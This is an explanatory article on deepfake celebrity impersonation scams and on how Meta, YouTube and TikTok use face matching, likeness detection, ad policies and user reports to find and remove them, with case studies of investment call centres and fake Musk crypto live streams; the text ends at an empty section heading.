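# How video platforms detect and remove deepfake impersonation scams

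## How a fake-celebrity scam reaches its victims

In a synthetic impersonation scam, criminals use AI-made or AI-altered video or audio of a real person to win a victim's trust. The person is usually famous, such as a prime minister, television presenter, billionaire or well-known doctor. The criminals use the person's likeness to sell nonexistent investments, run fake giveaways or market sham cures on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and similar services. The video is a lure, meaning the ad, live stream or post that first brings a person to the scam. It leads to a landing page, the website or chat where the criminals ask for contact details or money.

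Many of these lures are celebrity-bait ads, paid ads that misuse a famous person's image, real or synthetic, to draw people into a scam. According to *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026), the synthetic kind became a recognised problem for the platforms in 2023, when reporters tracked fabricated footage of Elon Musk promoting investment sites. Google tightened its advertising policy in March 2024. Health fraudsters use the same method. A study on the website of the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, gathered 350,549 Facebook ads from 2023 to 2026 in campaigns that impersonated doctors and celebrities to sell dubious treatments.

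### From the lure to the bank transfer

The best-documented investment scam campaign ran from Tbilisi, Georgia. The group behind it had 85 staff and took about $35 million from at least 6,179 people after May 2022. In March 2025 Swedish Television, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists) and about thirty partners published findings from files leaked from two groups of scam call centres, including the one in Tbilisi. The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025) follows one British victim, a franchise manager in his thirties, under the pseudonym Mark.

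Mark's losses began with a video in which Ben Fogle, a British television presenter, seemed to be trading cryptocurrency. Fogle had warned his Instagram followers about fake news articles on Facebook that claimed he had revealed a secret investment scheme on a morning show. Stocks, Mannering and colleagues (2025) also report in *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* that Mark remembered seeing the promotions in his Google News feed, and that Fogle's lawyers looked for the supposed footage but could not find it. The evidence for this lure is Mark's memory and Fogle's warnings, while leaked call recordings document what happened afterwards.

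The call centres paid affiliate marketers to place the ads, with a fee for each customer they brought in. *THE HUNT*, by the Swedish digital forensics non-profit Qurium, reconstructs the arrangement from the leak. It covers the larger group, the "Sapphire" network, which ran call centres in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus and used some of the same affiliates as the Tbilisi group. Sapphire first built a campaign page under a generic name such as Bitcoin 360 AI and hosted it with a provider that shields its customers' identities. It then listed the offer on GetLinked, a tracking platform, with the target country, the language and the fee. Affiliates who took up the offer bought ads on Facebook, Instagram, X and Microsoft's MSN, often using a celebrity's name. When someone filled in the form, the tracker logged which affiliate and which page had produced the lead.

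Sapphire paid about $1,000 for each person who deposited $250. It could afford this because it expected at least $14,000 from the average depositor. Qurium (2025) found that the network paid its affiliates at least $11 million in one year.

About one in 14 people who registered made a deposit, according to Qurium's *THE MILKING*. At that rate, an affiliate could spend some $70 on advertising per registration and still break even. Reaching each viewer costs far less. Which?, a British consumer group, describes a campaign with fakes of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time, in which £21,000 paid for more than 250 Meta ads in a month and reached up to 891,834 people, or about 2.4 pence each. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different campaigns, but it suggests that an ad can pay for itself even if only one viewer in two thousand registers and one in 14 of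 those makes a deposit.

The platform can see the ad, the account and payment method behind it, the audience it targets and the address it links to. The web host holds the landing page and can count its visitors. Neither can easily see who runs the operation. *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced hundreds of domains behind similar scams. It found 86.7% of them on one content delivery network, a service that relays traffic for many websites and so obscures where each one is hosted. The domains stayed active for 142 days on average. The criminals also kept their videos on a few of their own domains, presumably to avoid removal by the large video services. In such a campaign, the video may never pass through the platform that carried the ad, so a video detector there would have nothing to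 examine.

Once Mark had entered his details, the platform was no longer involved. A "conversion agent" telephones the new lead within a day, often within minutes, asks about age, salary and occupation, collects a copy of an identity document and helps with the first card payment, which was £250 in Mark's case. When researchers for Which?'s *We exposed a global AI scam* signed up to a similar scheme, they received dozens of calls a day and were also asked for £200 to £250. The call centres used internet telephone companies, which can see where a call really starts even when the victim sees a false number. Some scams continue in a chat instead. The messaging company can see which accounts are in contact and when, but it can't read the messages if the app uses end-to-end encryption.

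A "retention agent" then took over as Mark's personal broker. These agents have victims install AnyDesk, a remote-access program, which lets them see the victim's bank balance. A fake trading screen showed Mark profits of about £80,000. When he asked to withdraw the money, the agent demanded fees and taxes first.

Banks see little of a scam beyond the transfers. Mark tried to send £12,000 from accounts at Revolut and HSBC, and both banks blocked it. His broker told him to open an account at Chase, and the payment went through from there. Another victim, Theresa, told her bank, as instructed, that she was buying clothes, and sent £10,000 to a company that claimed to be a small clothing business in Birmingham. When a victim pays in cryptocurrency, the exchange sees the purchase and the wallet that receives the coins, but not the story that prompted the payment.

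Mark lost £27,000 within a month according to the Guardian, and at least £25,000 according to Stocks and colleagues. Across the leaked accounts, victims got back only 2% of their deposits. The two networks together took at least $275 million from 32,000 people, according to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*. Similar cases continue. Foran (2026) reported in *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* that an 86-year-old Canadian lost more than $900,000 after a deepfake of Prime Minister Mark Carney drew her in.

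### How criminals make the video and disguise the page

Most of the videos that Unit 42 examined started as genuine footage. The makers added an AI-generated voice track, then used lip-syncing software to match the speaker's mouth to the new words. A voice-cloning model may need only a few seconds of recorded speech, according to Rijo, and a consumer graphics card can now produce such a video in minutes. Criminal sellers charge roughly $60 to $500 for one. Because the studio, the lighting and most of the face come from a real broadcast, the signs of tampering are mainly around the mouth and in the sound.

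The landing page can look harmless to reviewers because of cloaking, in which the server behind a link shows an innocent page to visitors that look like the platform's review system and the scam to everyone else. Leathern and Chang (2017) described the technique on Facebook in *Addressing Cloaking So People See More Authentic Posts*. It still works often enough that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Vietnam-based advertiser over it in February 2026 and announced new AI tools to detect it (Meta, 2026).

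Scammers can also get a harmless ad approved and then swap its content. *The Hidden Game*, by the Canadian research group Social Media Lab, documents these "chameleon ads". One rotated six images, four of running shoes and two of Canadian politicians. Meta's public ad library listed it as active from 14 March 2025, but it had run for only 22 hours in total. If the advertiser switches back to the shoe images before a moderator follows up a complaint, the moderator finds nothing wrong.

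Generic names also make these scams harder to detect. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had published a warning about AdmiralsFX, the platform that took Mark's money, but the campaign pages that sent victims to such brokers used other names. A reviewer who compared the ad with the regulator's list would have found no match.

### Three routes onto a platform

Paid ads go through the most checks before publication. A mostly automated system reviews each Meta ad before it runs, usually within 24 hours, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*. The review may cover images, video, text, targeting and the landing page. Meta can review the ad again once it is live, users can report it, and Meta may require extra verification from advertisers it finds suspicious. Ads for cryptocurrency trading platforms need Meta's written permission, which gives scammers a strong reason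 to disguise the product. Google's *About the ad review process* describes a similar check, which takes up to one business day for most ads and starts again whenever the advertiser edits the ad. Google's AI removes clear violations and sends cases that depend on context to human reviewers, who also consider the account's history, according to *How automation is used in content moderation*.

A live stream can't be reviewed in full before it airs, so the early checks fall on the channel. YouTube's *Get started with live streaming* requires a verified channel with no streaming restrictions in the previous 90 days. A 2024 copy of the same guidance adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a channel's first stream, after which the owner can go live instantly. YouTube may also limit the audience of mobile streams from channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, according to its *Create a live stream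 on mobile*. Rules like these give criminals a reason to hijack an established channel with many subscribers and stream a scam from it, typically a fake cryptocurrency giveaway. YouTube can remove the stream and issue a warning or a strike, and a strike blocks the channel from streaming for 14 days, but people have already been watching by then.

Scammers can upload ordinary videos and create fake accounts for free, without going through ad review. Unit 42 found an X account with a pinned video of Musk that promised guaranteed profits, and a Facebook account named "Elon Musk Tesla Company". YouTube scans uploads for copyright and other purposes, and its likeness detection tool searches new uploads for AI-made use of an enrolled person's face. People enrol by submitting a government identity document and a selfie video. The tool scans each new upload once and matches faces but not yet voices.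 The enrolled person reviews the matches and can request removal. YouTube opened the tool first to creators in its partner programme, then to politicians, journalists and entertainers, and in 2026 to a much wider group, as Android Authority reported.

### What a detector has to decide

Detecting a deepfake scam involves separately determining whose face appears, whether the footage is synthetic, and whether it is a scam. Face matching addresses only the first. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares two embeddings to decide whether the faces belong to the same person. It needs a reference image, so it covers only people on a list, such as the more than 500,000 public figures in Meta's programme. A match does not prove that the footage is fake, and YouTube tells enrolled creators that likeness detection may return real clips of them.

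Deciding whether footage is synthetic is harder. Rijo cites a 2025 test in which none of three commercial tools, DeepWare Scanner, Attestiv and TrueMedia, reliably distinguished fake footage from genuine footage. Even a perfect tool could not establish fraud, since satirists make deepfakes too. YouTube therefore cautions in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal."

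One fake article in the leak carried a Canadian broadcaster's logo and a story about the actor Sandra Oh, and a scam like that can use genuine photographs. Unit 42 found an altered video of a woman who claimed to represent an investment bank and who would probably not be on a list of celebrities. Whether something is a scam depends largely on facts outside the video: who paid for the ad, whether the celebrity agreed to it, what the landing page offers and where the money goes.

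Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of scams that it catches. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are scams. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. The table shows an invented platform with 100,000 ads, of which 1,000 are scams.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
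| Legitimate ads | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All ads | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%, so more than half of the flagged ads are legitimate. If only 100 of the 100,000 ads were scams, the same detector would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 999 legitimate ads, so precision would fall to about 8%. Outsiders can rarely calculate recall for a real platform because they don't know how many scams it missed. Social Media Lab found that removed scam ads in Canada left no public record unless Meta had classed them as political, which makes the calculation even harder.

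### Where to intervene

The platforms focus mainly on recognising faces, Meta through its list of public figures and YouTube through likeness detection. They also want to remove scams faster, and Meta expects its new tools to speed up its response to user reports. Fogle wants the companies to employ more people to police their services, because the fake articles returned after his lawyers got them taken down.

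Which? argues for more checks on advertisers, particularly those whose accounts have long been inactive. It also wants the British regulator Ofcom to introduce its codes on fraudulent advertising without delay, as Cavaglieri explains in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*.

Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance broadcaster whose face scammers often use, wants platforms to be liable. He told Stocks and colleagues that the scams will continue until publishing such ads costs social media firms more than they earn from them. In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sought to hold Meta liable through a civil prosecution. According to BLB&G (2026), a law firm in the case, the complaint alleges that Meta deliberately weakened its safeguards against scam ads.

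Banks try to stop these scams at the payment stage. Revolut, Kroo and Chase told the Guardian that they invest heavily in preventing fraud. Two banks stopped Mark from sending £12,000, but he lost his savings through a third.

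## The platforms' approach: recognising stolen faces and removing the videos

Meta and YouTube argue that there are too many fakes for people to check, so software has to find the stolen faces and help remove the scams. Meta's platforms carry millions of ads a day. Many genuine ads feature celebrities, and scammers copy their look, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams*. In November 2025, Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year, or about 430,000 a day. He was responding to an investigation by Jeff Horwitz based on internal Meta documents.

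YouTube gives a similar reason for building a search tool to help people whose faces are stolen. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Likeness detection*, a television presenter can't watch every new upload and file a complaint about each fake.

Meta looks for signs of a scam and then checks for a matching face, while YouTube looks for a matching face first and then asks the person it belongs to whether the video is a problem. This difference explains most of the strengths and weaknesses of the two systems.

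### How software matches a face

The embeddings that face-matching software compares come from a neural network and often contain several hundred numbers each. Engineers train the network on many photographs of the same people until two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. A common way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is to treat each as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between them:

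similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A value near 1 means that the arrows point in almost the same direction. The software reports a match when the similarity is above a threshold the operator chooses. With a low threshold, it recognises faces that are small, blurred or slightly distorted by AI, but it also confuses people who look alike. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but makes the software miss more real matches. Meta and YouTube describe the comparison in their help pages but don't give a threshold.

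False matches become more likely as the software compares a face with more people. Suppose that it wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Comparing a face in an ad with photographs of one politician would then be very unlikely to produce an error, but comparing it with the embeddings of 500,000 people would produce on average one false match for every two faces examined. A platform can deal with this by raising the threshold for a match, narrowing the list of candidates or having a person check the matches.

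Face matching suits the usual deepfake impersonation scam, in which criminals alter little more than the mouth and voice in a real broadcast. But it can't distinguish the fake from the original.

Detectors that look for traces of AI could help, but they perform much worse on clips from real platforms than on researchers' older test sets. Chandra and colleagues (2025) showed this with *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, drawn from 88 websites in 52 languages. They used AUC to measure how well detectors separate fakes from genuine clips. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC of leading open-source video detectors was 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and models retrained on the new clips did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. The test doesn't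 cover generators and detectors that have appeared since 2024.

### Meta's checks on ads and accounts

In October 2024, Meta began testing face matching to detect celebrity-bait ads. If its automated review flags an ad as a possible scam and the ad seems to show a public figure whom scammers often use, the software compares the faces in the ad with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If a face matches and Meta determines that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. The company says it immediately deletes the face data taken from the ad, whether or not it finds a match.

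According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, the company makes the reference embeddings from a public figure's current and earlier profile photos and other photos the person has uploaded. It recommends having at least one picture that shows the person alone. A human reviewer sometimes does the comparison. Even after a match, Meta checks whether the image is being used to scam people, since the celebrity may have agreed to the ad.

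Meta therefore uses the face match as a second piece of evidence about ads it already suspects. This protects genuine celebrity ads and limits the number of faces the company has to process. But an ad that gets past the classifiers never reaches the face check. Meta can compensate by flagging ads on weaker signs, because the face check will clear some of the innocent ones afterwards. How much it does this is not public.

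Coverage also depends on who is enrolled. When Meta widened its tests in 2024, it enrolled public figures automatically and let them opt out. In the UK and the EU, where it launched the system in March 2025, they have to opt in. In September 2025 it extended face matching to accounts suspected of impersonating public figures in the EU, the UK and South Korea, and said that Instagram would follow. As Meta describes the method, the reference photos come from Facebook and Instagram, so it would have few to compare against for a public figure with no account on either.

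### YouTube's likeness detection

To enrol in YouTube's tool, a person submits an identity document and a selfie video, which can take up to five days to verify. YouTube makes a likeness template from the selfie video and from images of the person's face in their own uploads, and compares new uploads with this template. It does not check older videos, so a fake that was already online when the person enrolled won't appear in the results.

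Matches appear in a list in YouTube Studio, the site where creators manage their channels, and the person can filter the list by number of views. For each match, the person can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. When someone requests removal, YouTube may show its reviewers a frame from the selfie video so that they can recognise the person.

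The reviewers then apply YouTube's privacy rules. According to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*, they consider whether the video is realistic, whether the uploader labelled it as AI-generated and whether viewers can identify the person. They make exceptions for content such as parody and satire. A typical fake investment pitch is realistic, unlabelled and shows a famous face, so it should easily qualify for removal. But the criteria concern the depicted person's privacy, so reviewers don't need to look at the landing page or ask whether anyone is losing money.

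YouTube has since strengthened these complaints with a system, documented in August 2026, under which a "likeness claim" can block a video completely. The uploader can accept the claim or dispute it. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists the grounds for dispute: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the footage is not AI-made; or the person does not appear in it. Labelling the video as AI-made is not a defence, because a label does not give the uploader permission to use someone's face. In its announcement, YouTube gave no deadline for reviewing disputes and did not say how often they succeed.

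A likeness claim also does not count as a strike against the channel. That seems fair to a comedian who misjudged the rules, but it lets a scammer who loses a video this way keep the channel, unless YouTube acts under its separate rules against scams.

YouTube often compares the tool to Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted music and video. The legal basis is different, however, because a person does not own a copyright in their face the way a film studio owns one in its film. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* cites an argument from the University of Baltimore Law Review that platforms therefore lack a clear legal route to removal in some of the cases they detect.

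The tool's most obvious technical gap is that it does not match voices. YouTube's removal form asks whether the video copies the person's voice (Engadget, *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*, May 2026), but the tool would not detect a cloned voice over a picture of a trading chart. In October, Stout wrote in *Made on YouTube 2026* that YouTube planned to add speaking-voice detection before the end of the year to make matches more accurate. On 4 December the company began to roll out a tool that finds imitations of musicians' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). This helps musicians but does little against scams such as a fake prime minister selling cryptocurrency, because they imitate speech rather than singing.

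The other gap is that the person depicted has to do so much of the work. Entertainers have been able to enrol without a channel since April 2026, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), and channel managers and editors can act for an enrolled colleague. Otherwise YouTube accepts privacy complaints only from the person concerned, with limited exceptions such as legal representatives and guardians. It refuses complaints filed for employees or coworkers, as PPC Land noted. Viewers, who lose the money, have no part in this process, although they can still report a video in the ordinary way. If a celebrity doesn't check the list for a week, a scam that the tool found on the first day may stay up all week.

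TikTok has adopted a similar design. On 20 November 2026, ahead of a series of European elections in 2027, it launched a deepfake detection tool for public figures worldwide (CP24, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). Politicians and government officials verify their identity through an outside service and then receive notifications (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026). TikTok presented the tool as a defence against political disinformation. Television presenters, business leaders and doctors, whose faces sell many of the scams, are not in the group Kitson describes.

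### What the companies report

Meta published its main results in September 2025. In the first half of that year, user reports of celebrity-bait ads per ad impression (one showing of an ad to one user) fell by 22% worldwide. This rate can also fall because Meta shows more ads. If impressions had grown by 10%, for example, a 14% fall in reports would have been enough to produce the 22% figure. Meta did not publish the number of reports or impressions. It credited the fall to several measures introduced since 2024, only one of which was face matching. A fall in reports is also at best an indirect measure of harm.

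The second result is more informative. In testing, expanding face matching more than doubled the number of celebrity-bait ads that Meta could detect and remove. If both counts came from the same pool of ads, and the extra detections were really scams, then the older system caught fewer than half of the scams in that pool. But Meta did not give the size of the test, the number of scams that both systems missed or the number of legitimate ads that the new one blocked by mistake.

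Meta's list of enrolled public figures grew from nearly 500,000 in September 2025 to more than 500,000 by February 2026. That month, Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reported on lawsuits against three operations that had used celebrity images and deepfakes to sell false investments and health products. Enrolment figures show how many faces Meta can recognise but don't measure how many scams it stops, and the lawsuits show that large campaigns had still been getting through.

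YouTube has published much less. In March 2026 it said creators who had used the tool over the past year had flagged "relatively few" videos for removal, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. Amjad Hanif, a vice-president for creator products, said most of what creators found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business."

Most of the matches may be fan edits and harmless clips, but the remark covers a period when the tool served mainly creators, before YouTube opened it to entertainers and to all adults. It also came without figures for matches, requests or removals. The number of requests could also be small because the tool missed many fakes or because people didn't check their lists, and it would not include scam videos that YouTube removed under other rules. In January 2026 PPC Land documented scams on YouTube that used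 deepfakes of a creator who makes finance videos, and found the platform slow to remove them.

### What the rules forbid

Detecting a deepfake is of little use if the platform's rules allow it to stay up. YouTube, Meta and TikTok all forbid impersonation, but their rules differ on what counts as a violation.

YouTube's impersonation policy mainly covers channels that copy another channel's identity and content made to look as if someone else posted it. If an unrelated channel posts a fake of Martin Lewis recommending a trading site, the scam policy or the privacy process may be a better fit. Meta forbids both ads that use a public figure's image to scam people and accounts that pose as a public figure to do so. TikTok's 2023 guidelines banned synthetic media of public figures in endorsements, even without evidence of fraud.

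TikTok's approach is the simplest for a reviewer who already knows that a clip is synthetic, because the endorsement is visible in the video. It doesn't help when the scammer uses a genuine photograph. Meta's rule covers genuine photographs, but a reviewer has to establish that the ad is a scam, and much of the evidence is outside the ad. YouTube's privacy process doesn't require a reviewer to decide whether a video is fraudulent, but it normally requires a complaint from the person shown.

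Documents that Horwitz obtained show that in autumn 2024 Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in the country. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% of them, about 34, broke the company's rules. According to a presentation, the other 77% "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter." The scams Meta did not act on included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads from accounts posing as large technology companies.

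These were not all celebrity deepfakes, so the 23% doesn't measure how well Meta's rules cover synthetic impersonation scams. It does show that Meta could agree something was wrong with an ad and still have no rule against it. One reason to write rules narrowly is that real shops also offer large discounts, and a vague ban would catch some of them. Allowing ads that posed as technology companies is harder to excuse.

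In a closer example from April 2025, Meta staff found an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister and had run $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons. Even so, a face match would not have helped if the policy gave staff no grounds to act on it.

Internal documents from 2022 show that Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities or major brands, because such scammers might upset advertisers and public figures. This may help explain why face matching for public figures came before comparable tools for other kinds of scam. It also means that ordinary people, such as the supposed investment banker in the video Unit 42 found, got less protection.

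The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, criticised the enforcement of the rules as well as their wording. In June 2025 it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a manipulated video, reported by a user, in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appeared to promote an online game. The Board found that Meta allowed only specialist teams, and not its ordinary reviewers, to enforce the ban on posing as a famous person to defraud people. It thought Meta was probably leaving up a significant amount of scam content to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements.

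Meta could reply that a celebrity whose real ad is removed by mistake has a legitimate complaint, and that a reviewer with a few seconds to look at a clip can't know what the celebrity agreed to. Face matching can't show this either, because the face is the same in a real endorsement and a fake one. Asking the celebrity would settle it, and YouTube's tool does this for those who enrol.

### What happens when users report a scam

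User reports are supposed to catch what the software misses. By its own account, Meta handled them badly for years. In 2023 its safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The company said it hoped to dismiss no more than 75% of valid reports in the future.

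The 96% figure covers messages, not ads, and is three years old. Stone has said that Meta has since greatly increased its staff working on scam advertising, and that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide in the 18 months before November 2025. This fall doesn't show that Meta handles each report better, and people may also give up on reporting if nothing happens.

People can lose money when a platform ignores reports of a scam account. In October 2024 a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter, posted a picture of a fake employment badge with her face on it, and claimed she had made a fortune in cryptocurrency. She reported the account several times and asked her friends to do the same. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, lost C$40,000, and at least four other military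 colleagues lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment. The recruiter was not a public figure, so the celebrity programme would not have covered her.

European consumer groups ran a larger test of how platforms respond. Between December 2025 and March 2026, BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, and 13 consumer groups reported 893 ads that they considered fraudulent to Meta, TikTok and Google, across 13 countries. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* gives the outcomes:

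- Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received.
- TikTok removed 21% of the ads. In another 37% of cases it said that the ad had gone before it could review it.
- Google removed 60%.

The figures aren't directly comparable, since BEUC gives a rejection rate for Meta and removal rates for the others. If TikTok's two percentages refer to the same total, it removed about a third of the ads still available to review. The groups chose which ads to report and covered financial scams in general, including many without a famous face. A platform might disagree in good faith about some of them. But the groups specialise in consumer protection, and an ordinary user is unlikely to have more success reporting ads.

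On 21 May 2026 BEUC and 29 of its members filed complaints against the three companies under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission had been investigating Meta under the same law since April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it announced preliminary findings that Meta had breached the Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), these include that Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers use repeatedly, including ads with AI-made or manipulated content that impersonates public figures, and that it did not give users adequate tools to report scam ads. The Commission wants people to be able to report suspected scams in large numbers more easily, and the reviewers who deal with them to be better trained.

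Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision. Stone had said that the Reuters documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams."

### The privacy objection

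Face matching requires a platform to process biometric data, and critics worry about who gets scanned, how long the platform keeps the data and what else it might do with it. Meta's recent conduct gives this worry some basis. *Meta walks back facial recognition in Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, June 2026) reported that Meta had quietly added inactive face-recognition code to the app and removed it soon after the magazine Wired revealed it. The code was unrelated to scam ads, but people who distrust one use of the technology are likely to distrust the other.

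Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* lists several uses besides detecting celebrity-bait scams, including helping locked-out users recover their accounts and, in limited circumstances, finding content related to violent events or child sexual exploitation. Few people would object to these aims, but they show that a company can find further uses for such a system once it has built one.

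YouTube scans far more people's faces than Meta does. Meta says it uses technical measures to limit the number of images it checks, and in its anti-scam work it checks faces only in content it already suspects. It deletes bystanders' data after the comparison. YouTube has to scan the faces in every new upload, including children's, to find the people who have enrolled. It discards the scans of everyone else immediately and says the tool can't identify them. Its legal basis for scanning enrolled people is their consent, while for everyone else it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that can allow a company to process personal data without asking first.

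People who enrol give up more personal data. YouTube keeps the selfie video, the person's legal name and the likeness template for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they turn the tool off sooner. Meta discards each public figure's embedding after 12 months and makes a new one from the same photo. Social Media Today was concerned that Google holds a face scan matched to a government ID, but conceded that there isn't really another way to run such a tool. Without the ID check, a scammer could enrol as a celebrity and have the real person's videos taken down.

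On the evidence available, the objection is a good reason for strict limits on retention and reuse, but a weak reason not to check ads that already look fraudulent. Outsiders can't verify that the companies delete the data, which is an argument for independent audits. Singapore has ordered Meta to use face matching against impersonation scams. In Europe, public figures can choose whether to take part, and Meta warns those who refuse that it won't be able to use face matching to look for their image in scams. Refusing makes their biometric data safer but leaves their followers more likely to see the fakes.

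## Scams on live streams and the speed of removal

Removing a celebrity-bait ad a day late still protects the people who would have seen it the following week. But a scam on a live stream can take most of its money within a few hours, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so removing the stream the next day does nothing for people who have already paid. On this view, time to removal, measured from when a scam goes up until the platform takes it down, matters more than anything else a platform does.

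Iman Vakilinia, a computer scientist at the University of North Florida, found 18 fake cryptocurrency giveaway streams on YouTube in two days in May 2022. In *Cryptocurrency Giveaway Scam with YouTube Live Stream* (2022), Vakilinia wrote that such streams are easy to detect and that removing one "should not take hours."

### How a giveaway stream works

The scammers first need a channel with an audience, and they often get one by hijacking it. In October 2021 Google described a campaign in which criminals infected YouTube creators' computers with malware that stole browser cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in. An attacker with the right cookie can enter the account without the password. Hijacked channels sold for between $3 and $4,000, depending on the number of subscribers.

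The hijackers rename the channel after Tesla, SpaceX or a cryptocurrency company, replace its picture and usually hide its old videos. All the accounts in Vakilinia's sample dated from before 2015, and some still had old posts on unrelated subjects in a tab the hijackers had overlooked. A stolen channel comes with subscribers and sometimes a verification badge, which many viewers take as proof that the channel is genuine.

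The scammers then play a recording on a loop and present it as a live event. In 2022 the footage was usually real. Thirteen of the 18 streams replayed a July 2021 interview with Elon Musk, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and investor Cathie Wood. The scammers added the giveaway offer as on-screen text, whereas in a deepfake Musk himself seems to make the offer.

A QR code or a link in the chat leads to the landing page, which shows wallet addresses and a promise to send back double whatever the visitor pays in. The pages Vakilinia visited also displayed current cryptocurrency prices and a list of invented transactions. They had a support chat, and its answers convinced Vakilinia that a person was writing them.

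### The Elon Musk streams

On 18 June 2024, a live stream featuring a deepfake of Elon Musk raised $50,537 in about two hours. *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk*, from the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes how it worked. The operators ran it on a verified gaming channel with 420,000 subscribers, which they had renamed "Tesla". They looped a 200-second clip of a Tesla event in which Musk seemed to promise "automatic doubling" to viewers who sent Bitcoin, Ethereum or Dogecoin.

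The operators had switched off comments, so viewers who recognised the fraud couldn't warn the others. The only messages in the chat came from an account called "Elon Musk", which claimed that viewers had already sent more than 750 bitcoins. To take up the offer, people had to scan a QR code with their phones, which took them away from YouTube and any protection on their computers.

At that rate the scammers were taking about $420 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have cost viewers about $4,200. The stream ended at 9:33 p.m., more than seven hours after a user warned the channel's owner on the chat service Discord at 2:22 p.m. DFRLab's researchers learned of it at about 6 p.m., when YouTube's algorithm recommended it to one of them. The operators switched to new wallets during the stream, so DFRLab may have missed some payments. It is unknown whether the scammers took money at the same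 rate in the remaining hours.

Another fake Tesla stream that month ran for five hours. Engadget's *Deepfakes of Elon Musk are pushing crypto giveaway scams on YouTube Live* reported that more than 30,000 viewers were watching at one point, which put the stream at the top of YouTube's live recommendations. The channel had a badge that YouTube gives to musicians, a sign that someone may have hijacked it. YouTube took down the stream and the channel after Engadget contacted Google.

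Scammers often time fake live streams to real events that people are already searching for. On 13 October 2024, the day of a SpaceX test launch, a fake SpaceX channel was the top related search result on YouTube for many hours and displayed between 200,000 and 300,000 live views, according to *SpaceX Rocket Launching Scam* by the security company Trend Micro. Trend Micro reported that the scammers had created the channel, which had a music symbol in its name, so scammers don't always need to hijack an existing channel.

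The method still worked in 2026. On 15 October, while Tesla presented its new Roadster in Texas, scammers ran a YouTube stream that imitated the company's official broadcast, as Colliander (2026) reported in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna*. According to *Consumer Protection Tuesday* by Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, the audience exceeded 500,000, and hundreds of the exchange's customers tried to send money within about two hours. Coinbase blocked $4.7 million, or 91% of the total, which implies a total of about $5.2 million.

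It isn't always clear whether a channel's owner is a victim. The owner of the gaming channel in the June 2024 case dismissed warnings and restored 2,131 hidden videos soon after the stream ended. Within days the scammers were using another channel, which had 631,000 subscribers. Its owner publicly reported a hack and had the account back the next day. DFRLab suggested that some owners might lend their channels to scammers for a share of the money, but it had no proof.

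### The 26-week study of giveaway streams

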